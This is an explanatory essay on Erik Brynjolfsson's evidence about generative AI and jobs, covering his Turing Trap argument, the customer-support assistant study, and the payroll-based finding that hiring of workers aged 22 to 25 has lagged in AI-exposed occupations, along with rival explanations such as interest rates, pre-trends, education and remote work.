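# Erik Brynjolfsson's evidence on generative AI and employment, 2022 to 2026

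## From a warning about automation to a study of customer-support agents

Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford University, where he directs the Digital Economy Lab. He has written about computers and business since the 1990s. He and Andrew McAfee wrote two books on technology and work, *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014). His research is now central to a dispute among economists over whether generative AI, software that produces text, code or images, is taking people's jobs.

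His part in that dispute began with an essay in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. He followed it with a study of one company's support staff, and then with work on payroll records, which show that young people's employment has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. The essay had no new data, but it relies on a distinction that runs through everything he has published on the subject since. Automation means using AI to do a task in place of a worker, while augmentation means using AI to help a worker do more or do something new. For example, a program that answers a customer's email by itself automates the task, while one that drafts a reply for an employee to correct seems to augment the employee, though economists disagree about the second case.

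### The case against replacing people

The title of Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson thinks imitating humans was a poor goal for a research field. He imagines that the mythical craftsman Daedalus had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job the Greeks were then doing, such as herding sheep, making pots and chanting over the sick. Output per hour of labor would have soared, and the Greeks could have stopped working. But they would still have had no antibiotics or electric light, because the machines did only what Greeks already knew how to do. Most of the value that economies have added since then came from goods and services that did not exist in ancient Greece. He cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

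So replacing people creates less wealth than giving them new abilities. Brynjolfsson argues that who gets the wealth depends on who controls essential knowledge. He borrows from incomplete contracts theory, a branch of economics in which whoever controls an asset that others need can bargain for a larger share of the proceeds. An employer cannot own what is in an employee's head, so workers with indispensable know-how can ask for more pay and a say in decisions. Once a machine contains the same know-how, its owner can copy or sell it, and the workers have much less to bargain with.

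A fully automated economy could, in principle, share its output with everyone. But people who live on transfers and contribute nothing the owners need have little power to resist if the owners want to change the terms. Wealth also buys political influence, so the losers cannot easily use their votes to get better terms. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap, an equilibrium in which "those without power have no way to improve their outcomes." He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists promised that the winners would compensate the losers, but once the winners were richer and more powerful, they mostly did not.

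Brynjolfsson attributes the focus on automation to the incentives of the people who build, buy and regulate the technology. Copying a human skill is a convenient project for researchers because humans already show that it can be done. For executives, labor is usually the biggest item in the budget, and using a machine for one step of a process saves an easily measured amount without requiring them to rethink the business. He thinks this is a failure of ambition. Amazon changed what a bookstore was, while robot cashiers would only have cut the old bookstores' costs a little.

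Tax policy adds to the bias toward automation. If two ventures each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none, the first owes corporate and payroll taxes, and its employees pay income tax. The second may owe only corporate tax. In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, though the two rates had been equal in 1986. Investors could also defer the tax on gains until they sold, and their heirs could avoid it altogether. People tend to do less of whatever the state taxes, so taxing labor more heavily than capital encourages companies to replace employees.

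The example shows the treasury's loss more clearly than the owners' gain. An owner who clears $1 billion either way has no reason to care how much income tax the employees pay. The argument holds, however, if the incentive applies earlier, when the firm decides whether to hire at all. Payroll and income taxes widen the gap between what a worker costs and takes home, and the effective tax rates on equipment are much lower. Brynjolfsson wants the tax code to treat income from labor and capital equally, or even to favor wages. He does not want officials to pick technologies, because he doubts that they could tell in advance which inventions will augment people. He also wants public money for training, since a firm that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor.

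The trap takes effect more slowly because, as Brynjolfsson himself points out, jobs consist of many tasks and machines rarely take over all of them. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the job includes 26 other tasks. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that the number of radiologists in the United States had grown by 10% in a decade, despite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's earlier prediction that the profession would no longer need humans. Still, a worker can keep most of her tasks but lose the one that justified her high pay.

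### Whose task the machine takes

London's taxi drivers lost exactly that. They used to spend three or four years memorizing the street network for a test called the Knowledge, and then phone maps gave the same skill to everybody. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023), agree that taxi drivers' wages fell. Their objection is that the story has other people in it. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. Automating the drivers' rare skill had augmented everyone who owned a car and did not know the streets. (These are head counts. They are weak evidence about earnings, since many people drive for only a few hours a week.)

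Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb illustrate the point with a simple model. A product requires two tasks, and output equals the smaller of the two task outputs, Y = min(y₁, y₂). Few workers can do task 1 well, but anyone can do task 2. Without AI, firms hire only those skilled workers and have them do both tasks, because splitting the job between two people wastes effort. If a machine can do task 1 cheaply enough, firms can hire anyone for task 2.

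Some illustrative numbers, which are not theirs, show who wins. Take one skilled worker and two others, each with two hours to work:

- Before the machine, the skilled worker makes 1 unit and can earn at most 1. The other two earn 0.6 each outside the trade.
- With the machine, each of the three spends both hours on task 2, which would give 2 units. Splitting the job wastes 40% of that, and the machine costs a quarter of what remains. This leaves 0.9 per worker.

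If competition passes all of it on to the workers, the two unskilled workers' pay rises from 0.6 to 0.9 each, the skilled worker's falls from 1 to 0.9, and total pay in the trade rises from 1 to 2.7. This result depends on there being unskilled workers available to do the work. If all the workers had been skilled to begin with, adopting the machine would have cut their pay and helped nobody, which is Brynjolfsson's trap.

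Agrawal and colleagues also argue that augmentation can increase inequality. Computers and the internet count as augmentation because they did things no human could do, yet they raised the pay of educated people and left fewer middle-wage jobs.

This seriously weakens one part of the essay. Whether a machine copies a human skill is a poor guide to who will gain from it, and engineers who aim for "augmentation" may end up helping people who were already doing well. Brynjolfsson had partly conceded this when he wrote that most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation. His claim about bargaining power holds up better. In the rival model, too, workers whose skill the machine copies lose their leverage, and they can lose it before any firm buys the machine, because the threat of buying it is enough. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have the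 market power to keep the gains, which is the outcome Brynjolfsson fears. The critique doesn't affect his tax argument, since a tax on hiring discourages hiring whether the machine is classed as automation or augmentation.

### An assistant trained on the best agents

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb took one of their examples from Brynjolfsson's own research. He had studied a software assistant for human customer-support agents with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They circulated the results as a working paper in 2023 and published them in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 as *Generative AI at Work*, which covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat. The study was among the first to examine generative AI in a real workplace rather than in a laboratory task.

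The employer was a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms, and most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Their chats lasted about 40 minutes, and they spent most of that time working out what was wrong. Good agents ask more questions at the start. Knowing how to do this is largely tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down, unlike codified knowledge, which they can learn from texts or procedures. The assistant's developer tried to capture this tacit knowledge by training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, further on past conversations, with extra weight on those of the top performers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and agents used 38% of them on average.

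Most of the rollout took place between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021, and it was slow, which is what made the study possible. Every agent needed a three-hour lesson from one of two trainers, and the budget was limited, so people on the same team started in different months. In October 2020 an average of 5% of a team had access, and by January 2021 it was 70%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in an agent's output after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among colleagues who did not have it. Their equation is

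yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of issues agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term δₜ captures anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season, αᵢ captures the agent's lasting ability, and Xᵢₜ accounts for time in the job. AIᵢₜ changes from 0 to 1 when the agent gets access to the assistant, so β is its effect, and εᵢₜ is the variation the equation doesn't explain.

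The estimate of β was 0.30 extra issues resolved per hour, a gain of 15% on a base of 1.97. Nearly all of the gain came from speed. Chats became shorter and agents handled more of them at once, while the share of problems they solved barely changed. Without the controls for ability and experience, the estimate would have been 24%, because the agents who got the assistant were already somewhat better. The obvious weakness is that managers chose which agents got it first. To check whether this biased the result, Brynjolfsson and colleagues predicted each agent's start date from the date when the agent's team, office and employer first got the assistant, and the estimated gain went up. The figures were slightly different in the working paper, where Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) reported 5,179 agents, an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novices.

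The gains went mostly to less skilled and less experienced agents. With the assistant, agents in the bottom fifth by skill resolved 36% more issues per hour, while those in the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Among the best agents, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate answer when they could have written a better one.

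Novices may have learned from the assistant rather than just pasting its suggestions. The software sometimes went down for minutes or hours, and during these outages agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they ever had it. The benefit grew with months of use and appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy, so this evidence of learning is only suggestive. Weak agents' wording in chats also drifted toward that of strong agents, which is another hint that they learned.

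Staff turnover also fell. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the share who left was about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant, from a base of 25%. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues trust this result less than the others because each person quits only once, so they could not compare agents with their own past records. Managers may also have given access to people who seemed likely to stay.

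Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the assistant as augmentation, because the agent stays in charge of the conversation. Agrawal and colleagues call it automation, because it works out the right answer, as a good agent does, and leaves the rest of the staff to deliver it politely. Both descriptions fit. The worry from the 2022 essay also applies here on a small scale, since know-how that had belonged to the best agents was now in a product that another company owned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility of paying top performers for the training data they produce, but had no data on individual pay. Managers believed bonuses had probably gone up, but also said that firms commonly raise targets when too many people hit them.

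The 15% figure comes from an early assistant used in one occupation at one firm. The rollout ended well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and models have advanced greatly since. A current model might help a novice far more, or it might handle the whole conversation, so that no novice is needed.

### From productivity to the number of jobs

Even for its own time and place, the study could not show whether the assistant created or destroyed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say so plainly, since they had no data on how many people the firm wanted to hire, or of what kind. A gain in output per worker does not settle the matter either, because the number of workers a firm needs is the amount of work divided by what each one gets through. Suppose 100 agents handle all of a company's chats and each becomes 15% more productive:

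| Volume of chats | Agents needed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 ÷ 1.15 = 87 | 13% fewer |
| 15% more | 115 ÷ 1.15 = 100 | None |
| 30% more | 130 ÷ 1.15 = 113 | 13% more |

Every row has the same productivity gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did a calculation similar to the one in the first row and got 12% fewer worker-hours. They also explain how a firm's result could match one of the other rows. Many people avoid contacting customer service because the wait is long and the help is bad, so better service may bring in questions that nobody used to ask. The 2022 essay gives a more hopeful precedent, in which jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers and air travel grew so much that airlines needed more pilots. It is doubtful that customers have that much unmet demand for technical support, and a study of agents cannot measure that demand.

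It is also unclear whom a firm would hire. If a beginner becomes useful in two months, beginners are better value and the firm might hire more of them. It might equally decide that a system able to bring beginners up to standard could, with some improvement, replace them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both possibilities.

Call-center employment has since begun to shrink worldwide. Headcount peaked in December 2023 and is now 5.3% lower, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, which had not happened in any of the previous 62, going back to 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-center jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came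 out, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. Half of the call-center workers in those countries who move to other jobs go into customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

In the Philippines, home to most of the agents in the study, the industry has so far added jobs instead. Contact centers and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The count comes from the industry's own associations. Both this count and Revelio's can be correct, for instance if companies close call centers in rich countries and send part of the remaining work to Manila. The Philippine figure also stops at 2025, while the steepest worldwide drop came in the most recent quarter.

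Neither number measures the assistant's effect in 2020. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times that an industry can grow while AI displaces some of its staff, and hiring might have been stronger without AI. American proposals to discourage offshoring may also be holding back expansion. The technology on sale has changed too. Revelio Labs quotes the head of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, as saying that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

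## What payroll records show about young workers

The customer-support study could not show how many people the company went on to hire, but payroll records show how many people each employer has on staff each month. Brynjolfsson and two Stanford researchers, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, released a study of such records in August 2025 and have revised it twice since. In the current version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of widespread job loss, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen well behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. They do not present this pattern as proof that AI caused it.

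### A fixed set of firms

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Firms join and leave ADP's service, and one that left would look as if it had dismissed all its workers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This leaves between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers a month. They also use a smaller set of firms whose records go back to 2018.

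The sample favors firms that survived, and these tend to grow faster. Employment in the sample rose 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% rise in US nonfarm payroll employment. The sample also has more large firms than the country as a whole, more manufacturing, and more people in occupations with high AI exposure. Its advantages are size and speed. The government's monthly household survey reaches too few people to track groups as narrow as accountants aged 22 to 25.

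ADP sorts more than 7,000 job titles into standard government occupations. About 30% of workers have no title on file, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill the gaps from the same person's other records where they can. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, young workers' employment is 12% below its November 2022 level when the gaps are filled and 8% below when they are not.

ADP, which supplies the payroll data, also belongs to the Digital Economy Lab's corporate affiliate program and sponsors a separate research project. It has the right to review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information, but that right does not cover the conclusions. A bigger limitation is that outsiders can download the results for each occupation but not the payroll records, so they cannot check how the team cleaned and matched the data.

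### Which occupations count as exposed

The main exposure measure comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. They took the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate the extent to which a language model could do each one. They then checked these ratings against human ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by this measure and split them into quintiles. The least exposed quintile includes dishwashers, plumbers and home health aides, while the most exposed includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers.

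Chief executives are also rated as exposed to AI. The rating measures what software could do with an occupation's tasks, not whether anyone intends to replace the people in it.

Each quintile contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies widely. In November 2022, 38.3% of workers were in the most exposed quintile and 6.4% were in the least exposed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a public website that tracks the same kind of data. About 57% of 22–25-year-olds worked in the two most exposed quintiles.

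The other measure records what people actually do with AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude model, publishes an index based on several million conversations. Claude itself sorts them by occupational task and by type of use. It counts two types as automation:

- The user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document.
- The user passes back error messages until the result works.

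Three other types count as augmentation: improving a draft with Claude, asking it to explain something, and having it check one's work. The August 2026 paper calls these complementary use because "labor-augmenting" already has a technical meaning in growth economics. The boundary is debatable, since a programmer who spends an hour feeding errors back to Claude may be very much in charge of the work, yet this is classified as automation in the index.

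Both measures describe occupations, not employers. ADP removes the firms' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot look up which firms bought AI tools. A receptionist whose office has never used AI has the same measured exposure as one whose office uses a chatbot at the front desk.

### Where the 19% comes from

The first of the paper's six findings is that AI has not caused visible job losses across the economy. Even in the most exposed quintile, employment grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

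The second finding is the one that made the study famous. Over the same period, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. The kept-pace gap is how far the exposed group stands below where it would be had it grown as fast as the less-exposed group of the same age:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, or 19%

Suppose 1,000 young people worked in the exposed occupations in November 2022. By June 2026, there would be 890. If their numbers had grown like those of their peers, there would be 1,100. The shortfall is 210 people, or 19% of 1,100. It combines a drop of 110 from the original 1,000 with the 100 people that growth would have added.

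Older workers did not show a similar pattern. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations grew by about 10%, well within the range of growth in less-exposed occupations. A few large occupations do not account for the entire difference among young workers, whose employment rose in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed quintile but only about 30% in the most exposed.

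However, the gap overstates how many jobs young people have lost overall, because it can count the same person twice. Someone who becomes a health aide instead of a support agent lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group. The exposed occupations employed 57% of young workers, so an 11% fall there lowered the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset about 4 percentage points of that, so young people's total employment in the sample fell by only about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew.

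### The gap over time

The third finding is that the gap has widened since the first release. The headline figures are easy to misread on this point, because the paper changed its measure in August 2026:

| Version | Data through | Measure | Figure for ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within-firm estimate | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Within-firm estimate | 16% |
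| August 2026 | July 2025 | Kept-pace gap | 15% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Kept-pace gap | 19% |

The figures 13, 16 and 19 are not one rising series, because only the last two rows of the table show growth in the current headline measure. The first release of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and the November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compared exposure groups within the same firm, which removes shocks that hit the whole firm, such as a lost contract. The kept-pace gap makes no such adjustment. It also combines the fourth and fifth quintiles, while the within-firm headline compared the fifth with the first.

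The 16% decline is slightly too high even by the paper's own regression, which gave a decline of 15 log points. Log points are close to percentages when changes are small, and 15 of them convert to a decline of 14% (1 − e⁻⁰·¹⁵). The published figure appears to be e⁰·¹⁵ − 1, which measures how much employment in the least exposed group had grown relative to the most exposed group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the kept-pace gap because it requires no modeling choices. That is a fair reason, though they still had to choose which quintiles to group. They made the switch in the same revision in which the within-firm evidence got weaker. When they applied the August 2025 sample rules to the newest data, the estimate for the most exposed quintile shrank from 11.7 log points to 5.3 and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the fourth quintile grew from 10.5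 log points to 12.8. They disclose all this, but a reader who sees only the headline would think the evidence had strengthened on every measure.

The latest published kept-pace gap is for June 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its dashboard that month to provide monthly updates and last updated it on October 21, but the dashboard tracks employment by group and does not include a kept-pace gap. The lab's October commentary repeats the growth rates from July, so those rates are not evidence about the autumn.

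Young women's employment in the least exposed quintile complicates the picture of a steadily widening gap. Since November 2022, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year in the most exposed quintile and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed. In the latest year, it fell in both quintiles, by 5.4% and 3.6% respectively, while young men's employment in the least exposed quintile still grew. The least exposed quintile is small, so the decline among women there may be noise, but a gap can stop widening because employment in the comparison group starts to fall too.

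### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

The fourth finding is that the 19% gap comes from reduced hiring, so it does not mean that employers dismissed 19% of their young staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where she was not the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm. Since 2022, separation rates for young workers have fallen in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed. If firms were replacing their young employees with AI, separations should have risen. Hiring rates in the two groups, however, diverged after 2022.

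Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 or more by June 2026, so employers have to keep hiring new people to maintain the number of workers in this age group. If they hire more slowly, that number falls within a few years, even without dismissals. A general hiring slump would also hurt people at this age more than others, which is one reason to be careful about blaming AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of young workers exposed to AI by more than this turnover would explain.

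The first release already showed large losses in some occupations. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, reported in *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data* that by July 2025, employment of the youngest software developers was 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment of young customer service workers was down nearly 11%, while employment of health aides rose at every age.

### Where AI does the task, and where it helps

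The fifth finding comes closest to testing the distinction in *The Turing Trap*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a regression of each occupation's employment growth on three features of its Claude use: the amount, how much of it is automation, and how much is complementary. They expressed each feature in standard deviations, a measure of how much occupations typically differ.

For workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automation is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The difference is under 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Complementary use has the opposite age pattern and is associated with about 2.4 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49, and a somewhat smaller increase for those over 50. With usage data from September 2025 to April 2026, automation is still associated with lower growth for the youngest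 workers, by 8.4 points.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of use are associated with different outcomes, but it doesn't show that complementary use helps young people. The estimate for them is slightly positive with the older usage data, slightly negative with the newer data, and not statistically significant with either. The summary that employment is "flat or rising" where AI complements workers is true mainly because of experienced staff. *The Turing Trap* made the larger claim that augmentation creates new kinds of work, which an index of how people use Claude for existing tasks can hardly test.

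The sixth finding is that employers have adjusted how many young people they employ rather than their base pay, which shows little difference by age or exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson's explanation, in an interview with Big Think, is that people strongly resist pay cuts, so a manager finds it easier not to hire someone than to tell an employee that she will earn 10% less. This fits existing staff better than new recruits, who have no current salary at the firm to cut. Starting pay for young recruits shows no obvious link with exposure either, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research that employers are reluctant to cut starting pay too. The data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed occupations, so employers could be making some of the adjustment there.

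### Why beginners gained in one study and lost in the other

These results are hard to reconcile with the customer-support study, in which beginners gained the most. If AI makes beginners more productive, it is surprising that employers now hire fewer young people, and even more surprising that customer service is one of the occupations where they do.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) favor an explanation based on the kind of knowledge a job requires. They argue that generative AI is particularly good at reproducing codified knowledge, while tacit knowledge is harder to copy. Recent graduates have a lot of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, so on this account AI substitutes for junior employees and helps senior ones. Brynjolfsson told Big Think that AI learns much as college students do, by reading,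 whereas senior employees know "tricks of the trade" that nobody has written down.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model read ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each title from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and, separately, for tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

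The link between codified knowledge and young workers' employment is fragile. Codified knowledge is, almost by definition, what schools and colleges teach, and the link is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The data therefore can't separate AI's effect on the value of codified knowledge from other problems facing graduates. The link between tacit knowledge and experienced workers' employment remains significant after the same adjustment. The theory therefore has stronger support as an explanation of why older workers are doing well than of why young workers are not, which is the outcome that needs explaining.

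Brynjolfsson's earlier work is also hard to reconcile with this theory. In their customer-support study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond credited the AI assistant with picking up the best agents' tacit knowledge and passing it on to beginners. If AI can do that, experience protects workers less than the theory implies, and beginners should have become better value for employers. The August 2026 paper does not cite the study or try to resolve the conflict.

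Support agents type everything they tell a customer, so the transcripts already contained the best agents' skill, even though nobody had turned it into instructions. Perhaps tacit knowledge is safe from AI only where using it leaves no record. That would reconcile the two results, but older workers' advantage could then disappear as employers record more of what they do.

The two studies also measure different things. The support study counted people as novices if they were new to the job, whatever their age. The payroll study groups people by age, so it would put a 45-year-old in her first week at a call center with the experienced workers. The support study followed people who already had jobs, and a firm may need fewer beginners if each one handles more chats. The early assistant only suggested replies, whereas young people's employment has fallen most where users now hand tasks over to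 AI.

These differences could explain much of the contradiction without any theory of knowledge. They do not explain why firms would cut back on beginners, who are paid less and whom the assistant helped most, while keeping higher-paid senior staff. The theory's explanation is that senior staff have knowledge the software lacks. But Brynjolfsson pointed out to Big Think that firms that act on this may have trouble later, because senior workers start out as junior ones.

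## Whether AI caused the gap

Occupations that are highly exposed to AI also employ many graduates, often let staff work from home, and held up unusually well during the pandemic. Any of these could have affected how many young people they hired after 2022. In the summary published with the August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that they could not yet say definitively whether AI had caused the gap.

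For their main test, Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the growth of young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile between November 2022 and June 2026 and subtract the growth in the least exposed quintile. They then repeat the comparison while adjusting for some other feature of the occupations. If that feature were the real cause, the difference should shrink toward zero. These are the results in percentage points, for two sets of firms:

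| Adjusted for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Suitability for working from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9* |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and degrees together | −8.0* | −5.1* |

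\* Not statistically significant, even at the 10% level.

Only accounting for education changes the gap much. Leaving out technology firms reduces it from 19.3 points to 16.6, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it. So neither the technology industry's retreat from its pandemic hiring spree nor a 2022 tax change that made software developers more expensive to employ explains much of the gap.

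### Interest rates and timing

AI may have arrived too late to start the decline. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examined 238 million American job ads and found that vacancies in the quintile most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out in November. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate increases in 40 years that March. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone with access to the same job ads can check the dates.

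They also doubt that companies could have reorganized so fast. About half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't release the business version of ChatGPT until that August. At the end of the year, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI in production within six months.

A general hiring slump shrinks the 22–25 group most because its members soon turn 26. Iscenko and Curto Millet illustrate this with an occupation that has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. A quarter of the 22–25 group turns 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group shrinks by 25%. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it.

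This could produce a gap between occupations only if hiring slowed more in the exposed ones, as the job ads suggest it did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar divergence among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree. In those groups, exposed and less-exposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new recruits.

To test whether interest rates explain the gap, Brynjolfsson and his coauthors use three other economists' estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. Occupations more exposed to AI tend to respond less. Construction, for example, responds strongly but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity lowers the main estimate only from 17.9 points to 17.8.

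That result is not decisive, because the sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and does not separate young workers from older ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital, and a measure that mainly reflects construction and manufacturing could miss that sensitivity.

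In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared exposure groups within the same firm and found that the decline became significant only in 2024. They conceded that the earlier falls were probably due at least partly to other factors. Accepting this means giving up the idea that young people's jobs began to disappear because of ChatGPT's launch. The later date also makes AI a more believable cause of the decline that followed, since by 2024 firms had had time to buy the tools and change their hiring plans.

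### The decline before ChatGPT

A pre-trend is a difference between the compared groups that began before the supposed cause arrived. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, find one in unemployment-insurance records. (Three of the five researchers belong to the lab Brynjolfsson directs.) Workers in AI-exposed occupations are normally much less likely than other workers to be claiming benefits. Their advantage grew during the pandemic, shrank sharply from early 2022, and had vanished in some quarters after 2023. Their risk of unemployment leveled off after ChatGPT's launch, when an AI shock should have raised it.

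Frank and colleagues also find that the shrinking advantage follows the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Once they account for the rate, the period after ChatGPT's launch adds almost nothing to the explanation. Their records contain only one steep rise in rates, which weakens this evidence, because anything else that changed in 2022 and stayed changed would fit nearly as well.

Unemployment insurance claims are also a poor way to look for the gap found in the payroll data. They mostly count people who lost a job, whereas the gap comes from people employers never hired. If firms keep their staff but stop recruiting, claims can level off while young people's job prospects get worse.

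Their evidence from 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles is more relevant. Months before ChatGPT was released, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. They were also getting fewer well-paid jobs, which suggests a wider problem for graduates. The profiles include only jobs that started by December 2024.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that there was a pre-trend but argue that it ended too soon to explain the gap. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. By November 2022 it was back near its 2018–2019 level, and it then fell about another 17 points. If exposed occupations had only been giving up their pandemic gains, the fall should have stopped in late 2022.

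This is a good answer to the theory that a temporary boom was wearing off. It works less well against a lasting change that began before ChatGPT, such as weaker demand for graduates or the spread of remote work.

### Education as a rival cause or a channel

Adjusting for education, by comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates, cuts the estimate by half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other, but makes both estimates much less precise. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so there are few good comparisons. The published standard errors imply a 95% range from a decline of about 19 points to a rise of 1 point in the 2018 sample, and from a decline of 21 points to a rise of 9 points in the other. Both ranges include zero and the original estimate.

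Education may have contributed to the gap independently of AI. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less skilled, or employers may want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to software. If so, the smaller estimates, which adjust for education, are the better ones.

Adjusting for education may also remove part of the effect that the study is trying to measure. If AI replaces codified knowledge, it will do the most harm in occupations that employ many graduates.

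Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Young people's employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, and the pattern was similar for workers up to age 30. Worse college teaching can't explain this pattern. But in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and differed little by exposure. This fits a general slump in graduate hiring at least as well as it fits an effect of AI, although these occupations also vary less in exposure.

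Frank and colleagues have evidence against the channel theory. They used millions of course syllabi to estimate how much each graduate's coursework covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates with more of this coursework found their first jobs slightly sooner. If AI had made such knowledge less valuable, they should have taken longer. But the effect is tiny, and because students choose their own courses, the coursework may not have caused it.

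### Remote work

Beginners who work from home take more of a senior colleague's time to supervise and learn more slowly, so employers who went remote may have come to prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, test this idea with 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most open to remote work are largely those most exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so a study that measures only one of the two can easily attribute the other's effect to it.

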